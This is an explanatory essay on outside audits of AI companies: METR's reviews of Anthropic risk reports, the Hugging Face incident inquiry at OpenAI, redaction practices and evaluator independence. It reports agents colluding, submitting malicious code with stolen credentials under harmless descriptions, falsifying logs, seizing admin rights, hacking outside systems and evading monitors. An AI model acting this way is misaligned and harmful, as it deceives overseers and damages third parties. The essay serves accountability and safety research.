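METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared with METR: the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not reached a higher threshold for autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", which confirms in writing the facts that an evaluator's conclusion depends on but that the evaluator can't easily check. METR followed up on some of the answers, asking how Anthropic had tested the accuracy of its monitors, how much its training might have distorted the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic's staff answered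 some questions in writing and others in calls.

METR graded 16 claims for the quality of the reasoning and, where it applied, the adequacy of the information. It found no problem serious enough to overturn a conclusion, and agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might reason in a misaligned way almost by instinct, without writing down anything that Anthropic's tests would catch. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. It also raised more technical objections. For example, Anthropic had treated the model's weakness to jailbreaks as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought the two were almost unrelated.

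An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's argument, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had addressed many of the problems in the meantime. At METR's suggestion, it also gave readers some description of the redacted evidence on how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. These improvements are a benefit of outside review, and probably a larger one than the verdict. But the public could read only the improved argument, so it could not judge how good Anthropic's reasoning had been before METR saw it.

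METR dealt with this better the following spring in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again provided an unredacted report and other materials. METR reviewed the version dated 11 February, and Anthropic sent it a revised version on 3 March. On 12 March METR published a review of each, with an appendix on the differences. It judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised a further review if the final text contained changes that affected its opinion.

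The May review was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic supplied non-public material, and METR also drew on what it had learned during an earlier review. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim. Much of the argument relied on a survey of how staff used the model, but the survey had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that METR distrusted, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could accelerate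 research to a dangerous degree well before that point.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by May its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The evaluations are fairly strong evidence, though the absence of reports is weak evidence. METR was right to judge the risk separately from Anthropic's argument, since a company can be correct about a risk without having shown it. The more worrying finding is that Anthropic had approved a weak argument on one of the subjects it considers most dangerous, which readers would miss if they read only that METR "agreed with Anthropic".

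METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would show progress earlier. It again published an updated review alongside the original to account for changes Anthropic planned. Even with those changes, the update found the argument inadequate, as the original had.

On 20 October METR published its review of the misalignment chapter of the August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described METR as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. METR had split its verdict in much the same way in May.

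The August report contained some reasons for caution. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points to a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour, and a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these incidents, but they also suggest that its safeguards were a poor basis for reassurance.

In 2025, METR cited the models' limits as one reason for not worrying about hidden reasoning, and in May 2026 it relied on those limits more heavily. That argument gets weaker with each new model. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so a later review may not be able to use the same argument. Anthropic's next risk report, due by February 2027, will be the best evidence of whether the company took the October criticism seriously.

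### When Anthropic has to accept a review

METR has reviewed risk reports from Anthropic, but Anthropic's own rules don't require outside review of every report. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and to "work toward" comprehensive outside review. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that an outside researcher could not meaningfully assess the conclusions from the public version.

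A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross the threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold can also be crossed through a "dramatic acceleration", in which the pace of AI progress at least doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' normal progress in one year. If the company's effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, a doubled pace would mean growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

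METR's November estimate is close to this threshold. METR estimated that the recent pace was roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI probably explained most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report and the policy together and thought the threshold had probably already been crossed. But Anthropic decides whether it has been crossed, and its definition is stricter than METR's headline number. The company compares the current pace both with the pace it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models. Anthropic could still reasonably conclude that the threshold has not been crossed.

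The rest of the procedure is stronger than the trigger:

- **Choosing reviewers.** They need experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and must know how such tests can mislead. Their success should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The reviewing organisation can't hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and nor can the people doing the review or their managers, who also can't have family, romantic or shared living arrangements with anyone there. Anthropic consults its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the choice.
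- **Access.** Every section of the report goes to at least one reviewer, and the only redactions are those that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights.
- **Subjects.** Reviewers comment on whether the information is sufficient, how good the reasoning is, where they disagree and how to reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable.
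- **Publication.** Apart from confidential information, reviewers can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The Trust can also request a public or private review at any time, even when one isn't required. Under a separate provision, Anthropic commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check is closer to an audit of conduct than METR's work on the risk reports is, but it doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

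External reviews usually come too late to affect the decision to approve a report. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have usually approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board sees the report. METR published its reviews of the Opus 4.6 report 29 days after the date of the earlier version, but its October review appeared at least seven weeks after the August risk report. A thorough review may take longer than a month.

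Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the text at any time. This seems right about the review rules as written. Anthropic has done more than those rules require. It commissioned the pilot review before they existed, and METR's access has grown since. But a voluntary practice is easier to drop than a rule, especially after an unfavourable review.

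### Investigating what went wrong

A claim-based audit can test only the claims a company has thought to make. Before July 2026, OpenAI had little reason to claim anything about whether more than a thousand agents might find one another and work together. METR responded to the Hugging Face break-in by proposing a standard way to investigate such events, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log every incident in which agents acted against their users' or developers' intentions and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the major developers in its Frontier Risk Report.

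METR divided the questions into two groups. The first covers what happened: which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers why it happened, including whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular parts of training. To answer these, outsiders would need to run the models themselves and analyse the training data.

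METR published the proposal on 28 July. The next evening two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, arrived at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The planned two days became six because they raised questions about the data in their first private report and noted in their second that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and again for 15 and 16 August. The public report came out on 26 August.

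The inquiry was narrower than the proposal. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and collaborated, and whether they hid anything. METR lists several subjects as out of scope: how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The researchers also couldn't experiment on the main model involved to see what made it misbehave. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, which was a sensible precaution, and told them that its own researchers had no access either.

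Within these limits, OpenAI gave the researchers fairly generous access. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and eventually about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it used a simpler search that returned every transcript from the relevant tests in which an agent had used the main message channel.

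The team itself checked whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the messages on the channel. Because many transcripts had small gaps, it estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of what the agents did there. Other investigators could use this method, since it doesn't rely on the company's choice of search terms. It does rely on having a complete collection of messages, and the team found that agents had also communicated in other places, although probably much less.

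If OpenAI had held the researchers to the original two visits, they would have unknowingly published a less accurate account. They had assumed that a word recurring in the messages was the name of a phase in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. Cotra told a New York Times reporter that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, in an article reprinted by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

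### Using AI to read the evidence

The evidence included some 1,300 transcripts, too much for people to read in six days. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Two million tokens is very roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Over the three visits, OpenAI raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

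The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk complained mainly that the AI was credulous and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

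GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were using a model to report on the conduct of its own copies. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model might have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but that model might well have been just as easy to mislead, and OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts. METR thought a careful human with enough time would have made far fewer mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

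Investigators can't assume that the logs are intact either. The team estimated that agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, though these falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot. By the time OpenAI collected the messages on 20 July, agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that any agent had altered the messages in an important way but couldn't rule it out. In October it argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. For an auditor, this protection is at least as important as working inside the company, because embedded evaluators depend on the same records.

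### What the inquiry left out

METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private report, and METR paraphrased others. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. It also acknowledged that its researchers had worried a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions.

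Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, thought the inquiry had covered only a small part of the affair. He considered the later episode, in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had dealt with it. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole two months in less depth. METR did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it, so the public depends on OpenAI for everything outside the agreed dates. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

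These criticisms are mostly about OpenAI's terms, and they seem fair. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent and promised to support future investigations better. METR also praised OpenAI for sharing so much, and no law required it to give outsiders access. The report is probably about as good an account of what the agents did during one week in July as three people could produce in the time, but it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

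Anthropic offered METR more time. In early September it announced an eight-week investigation, with a possible extension, into four incidents in which its models had hacked into other organisations' systems, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a commentary hostile to both Anthropic and METR. That is about two weeks per incident, compared with six days at OpenAI for part of one incident. METR had not listed a report on the four incidents among its publications by 5 November, when the original eight weeks were ending.

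## What the public gets to see of an audit

An evaluator who has worked inside an AI company usually writes a private report for the company, which can contain anything the evaluator learned there. The evaluator also writes a public report, released after the company has had a chance to remove confidential information. METR did this for three projects in 2026, each on different terms, and the public learned much more from some than from others.

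Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's agents tried to get around a control in 12 of 600 test runs. The private report includes these numbers, the internal model's name and quotations from the agents' reasoning. The company's staff correct any mistakes, then ask the evaluator to remove what they consider secret. That might include the model's name, the quotations and even the number of runs, which can reveal how heavily the company tests. The evaluator can object, but the contract determines who has the final say. The evaluator then publishes the report, with a statement about the redactions if the contract allows one. Readers may learn only that the agents "occasionally" tried to get around controls, which is true but doesn't tell them whether it happened in 2% of runs or 10%.

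### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that their agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not a robust one.

Each company gave METR its best internal models, their raw chains of thought, and information on how fast its models were improving. According to URIBurner's online summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company between early March and early April, the companies decided in April what METR could disclose, and METR finished the public report by mid-May. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the public report is over 300 pages long.

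The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements that had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

The companies still had a good deal of control. Any company could leave the project without public notice until it approved the release of its non-public information, so one that disliked its private report could have left and kept the findings private. The four named companies stayed, but the public would not have been told if a fifth had left.

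The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR also says that companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. Both statements can be true, but someone who reads only the first would probably underestimate how much the companies removed.

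METR says, with unusual frankness, that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the project's design and which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is good editing. The test of relevance is more worrying, because a fact may have little bearing on whether agents could go rogue and still show that a company is careless. The lack of comparisons is probably a larger loss. METR had put similar questions to four competitors in the same few weeks, so it was in a better position than anyone else to say which of them had the weakest safeguards, which customers and legislators would have liked to know.

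In return, METR got enough access to reach a firmer conclusion. It told its supporters in June that it could bound the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed. METR stands by the report's conclusions but thinks future assessments should have clearer standards for what the public and the assessor get to see.

### Statements about redactions

Evaluators were describing redactions before 2026, though less formally. After METR tested GPT-5, its researcher Lucas Sato wrote in an online comment that the redacted material consisted of details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report for OpenAI. He added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. For Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented publicly on Anthropic's choices.

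A list like Sato's is useful because it lets readers disagree with the evaluator about what matters, which they can't do if the evaluator only says that the redactions were unimportant. For example, someone who thinks that a model's reasoning is the best evidence of its intentions will know that some of that reasoning is missing.

METR published its approach to transparency on 14 October 2026. In the assessment of Anthropic that came out three weeks later, this approach meant METR could disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This is a fairly low minimum, since readers still don't learn what was redacted.

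The public will often see much less than the auditor, because companies keep secret much of the evidence on each of the subjects METR wants to study. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether training may hide signs of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up progress.

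### The speed of research at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, it could use benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, records of code, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Anthropic was generous with its researchers' time, and two who specialised in measuring this speedup met METR often.

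METR then gave Anthropic a private report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. It also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so only a summary is public. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, including its estimate that the pace had roughly doubled.

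The published report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so that readers can trace a conclusion back to its support and see whether that support is public. An entry might disclose that METR had figures on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms without giving the figures or showing which conclusion they supported. METR says that this table, together with notes in the text, covers every redaction that was important to its conclusions. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret, so some of the descriptions will probably be vague.

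The table below applies the same method to the report's main findings. For each finding, it shows the relevant kinds of evidence that METR lists and what the public can learn from the report's summary.

| Finding | Relevant evidence METR had | What the summary gives readers |
|---|---|---|
| Since October 2025, benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before | Scores for released and internal models | The estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
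| Faster growth in training compute did not cause this | Training compute in many areas | METR's statement that it is confident |
| AI use may have doubled the pace of progress | About 15 interviews; surveys of staff by team | A general description, with a warning that such self-reports are hard to interpret |
| No significant bottleneck was visible for the next 12 months | Data on algorithms, compute and data efficiency; Anthropic's own analyses | The conclusion, with a warning that METR's understanding changed several times |

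Only the finding on benchmark scores comes with a number and a margin of error. The finding on bottlenecks matters most for the future because it bears on whether progress will speed up further. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal for questions this important.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements, and that the redactions limited how far it could share more detailed estimates.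 Outsiders can't easily settle the matter with public data either. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

One of METR's findings reached the public nearly intact, and it shows what an outside reader of private documents can contribute. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's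 leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately gave Anthropic's central estimate but left out the doubt about it. That doubt mattered because a doubling of the pace of progress is one way to cross the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted quotations from its private report and apparently chose not to, which deserves some credit. Without METR, nobody outside the company would have known that the two versions differed.

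### The summer pilot at OpenAI

The public learned much less from the work that METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, the configuration of its monitors, internal documents, and interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system.

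The evaluators' 61-page private report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended, and the evaluators had no right to disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything from it. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that they said the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring fully transparent to the public. According to CNA, they expected future evaluations to be more open.

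Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed the most serious finding or nothing at all, even though the summary mentions no redactions. This was a step back from the GPT-5 evaluation a year earlier, when METR could list what OpenAI had removed. The researchers saw much more of OpenAI's internal systems this time, and it would be understandable if OpenAI agreed to this partly because it controlled what was published.

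The pilot was still useful because the private report reached people who could repair the system, and OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards. But METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's patches, and the summary describes the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already changing it. The public therefore knows that the monitoring had weaknesses in July, but must rely on OpenAI's claim that it fixed them.

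### Bargaining over publication

At the time, evaluators and companies were negotiating the terms for embedded work. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

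To prevent leaks to rivals, the negotiators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. In a field this small, the second measure could have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would have made comparisons between companies even harder.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. The terms it announced a week later followed this distinction fairly closely, since METR may publish without approval but SecureBio needs it.

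OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It described its standard practice as redacting confidential information and letting evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot didn't follow this practice, because its researchers had no right to make that disclosure. OpenAI may have been describing the terms it meant to offer next, and in November Apollo and Transluce got the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

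Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in technology contracts and cause little trouble in most industries. In AI, according to a person with knowledge of past dealings, the information a company considers its crucial intellectual property can be the same information outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they have to give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. The White House Accord doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't specify how reviews should work.

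### Secrecy and a reader's ability to check

Companies have two reasons for keeping audit evidence secret. The first is security. A full description of the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring could help an attacker, and it might help a future model trained on the report. This is a good reason to delay publication, but it becomes weaker once the company has fixed the weaknesses. Security researchers often publish the details of a software flaw once the maker has fixed it, and an evaluator could do the same, preferably after checking the fix.

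The second reason is competition. Anthropic redacted the November assessment to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

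The argument is a good one, though it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. It is a much stronger reason to withhold methods than measurements, because a competitor who learns that Anthropic's progress has doubled still doesn't know how to double its own. Anthropic seems to have made roughly this distinction, since it let METR publish the growth rate. Unfortunately, a legislator would also need to know about the methods and the remaining bottlenecks to judge whether progress will speed up again.

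Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues the opposite, that evaluators should publish their evidence. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Published evidence would let scientists outside the companies help set safety standards. It would also help them tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which is very difficult when the evaluator publishes only an overall verdict. Companies would benefit too, because they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents.

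Anthropic wants to keep rivals from copying its research methods. It has much less reason to object to disclosing how a company monitors its agents, since everyone is safer if rivals copy a good monitor. Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for evidence about safeguards and weakest for evidence about what makes models better. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, described its methods but left out the instructions METR gave its AI analysts.

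Companies also fear leaks from the evaluators themselves. In February 2026 METR described six levels of confidentiality for its information. Only researchers directly involved in a project know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Two attacks on its systems later that year had little effect, but one included a failed attempt to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. These incidents are a good reason to screen evaluators and keep files on company devices, but not to redact published reports more heavily, because redaction doesn't protect the evaluator's own files from theft.

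There are options between publishing everything and publishing only a verdict. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises an earlier METR proposal under which companies could share sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should obtain the full November report, and backs journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion to subpoena Anthropic. It would be simpler to let a second evaluator read the unredacted 100 pages and publish whether it agrees with METR. Readers still couldn't check the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one team's interpretation of ambiguous data.

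### How to read a redacted report

Readers can usually learn more from the terms of publication than from the amount of missing text. When evaluators are free to disclose redactions, as METR was in November, their statement that nothing important is missing is useful evidence. If they aren't free to, readers can't infer anything from the absence of such a statement and should treat the report as a summary that the company was willing to release.

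What the company was allowed to remove also matters. If the contract fixes narrow categories in advance, as in the terms for METR's embedded team at Anthropic, a redaction mostly shows that the passage fell into one of them, and is little evidence of whether it was embarrassing. If the company can remove anything non-public, it may have removed trade secrets or bad news, and readers can't tell which, but they can look at what it let through. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that Anthropic's progress had doubled, at a time when its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. That is some evidence that Anthropic was not simply suppressing inconvenient findings.

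Even an honest statement about redactions covers only part of what the public doesn't see. An evaluator may drop a claim before the company asks, as METR did in the spring. It may also soften the wording. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. Some evidence never gets into the company's own report, so there is nothing to redact. For its May review of Anthropic's chapter on automated research, METR also had a non-public supplement with an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from the staff survey.

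Readers can still compare the visible evidence with the conclusion. In the November report, the whole confidence interval for benchmark growth, 1.5 to 2.8, is above 1, which supports the claim that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has sped up, if readers trust the underlying scores. The published figures don't show whether the increase is more or less than a doubling. METR's own range for the overall pace is wider, at about 1.3 to 3, because it reflects more uncertainty than the benchmarks alone. For the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, readers have much less evidence and mainly have to decide how far they trust METR.

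Later publications will give the public more to compare. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy. METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. If it does, readers could easily check whether companies can still leave without anyone knowing.

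## Money, staff ties and the independence of evaluators

When a company has removed much of the evidence from a published report, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgment, so it matters whether the evaluator has a reason to go easy on the company. METR takes no fees from AI companies, which removes the most obvious reason. But an evaluator that takes no fees may still sell the company's products, hope the company will buy it, depend on donations from people with a stake in the company, employ people who used to work there or would like to, or need the company to invite it back.

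### How evaluators come to depend on companies

Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays it to evaluate and the two companies also sell products together. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and joint products for banks, healthcare and government. Accenture earns more when its clients trust Claude, so a damning report by Faculty, its AI business, would make other Accenture teams' work harder even if Anthropic never complained. When NPR asked for comment, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address the possible conflict.

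An accountant would probably worry less about the fee than about an evaluator's other business with the company. Companies pay their own financial auditors, but after Enron the US Congress barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter similarly rules out other significant business with the company. It also rules out payment that depends on the findings, but not fees in general. Accenture fails this test as long as the business group exists. Apollo is developing software to monitor AI agents, and could also fail if the AI companies it evaluates become important customers.

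Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest, the prospect of being bought by OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, which seems fair. But Goodfire's investors now know roughly what OpenAI might pay, and some may want to keep a sale possible. The harm is limited for now because Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and nobody is relying on it to judge the company.

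METR is funded by donations, and its critics have looked at where the donors' money comes from. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed, in an X post that drew nearly 5 million views, that the money traces back to Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without verifying it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Bass argues that this wealth helps fund the philanthropic bodies Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR.

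Forbes estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. A report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would reduce the stake's value by about $77 million, more than the $71 million METR raised in six months. So the sums are large enough to matter in principle.

Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. A foundation would still have less to give away if its shares fell. But Bass's argument also needs evidence that a donor has influenced what METR writes, and Protos reports none. The direction of any such influence is also hard to predict, since people who fund AI safety may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one.

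METR limits the problem partly by having more donors, which gives each of them less influence. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* names supporters outside this circle, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described it as open to donations from employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR has since tightened this rule and now says it takes no donations from those companies' employees.

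Staff ties are harder to avoid. METR employs people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Barnes worked at two of the three. METR disclosed in one report that it shared a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff, and that people on the project had "close personal relationships" with others. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies. This is a good answer to concerns about past jobs, since a former employee knows where to look and may have left because of a disagreement about safety.

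This reply is weaker when applied to future jobs, because someone hoping for an offer has something to lose while the evaluation is still going on. AI companies can pay far more than a nonprofit. Barnes wrote that fundraising constrained METR's recruiting to some degree, especially given how fast pay at AI companies was rising. An evaluator who wanted to move could protect their chances by describing a serious finding a little more gently, without falsifying anything.

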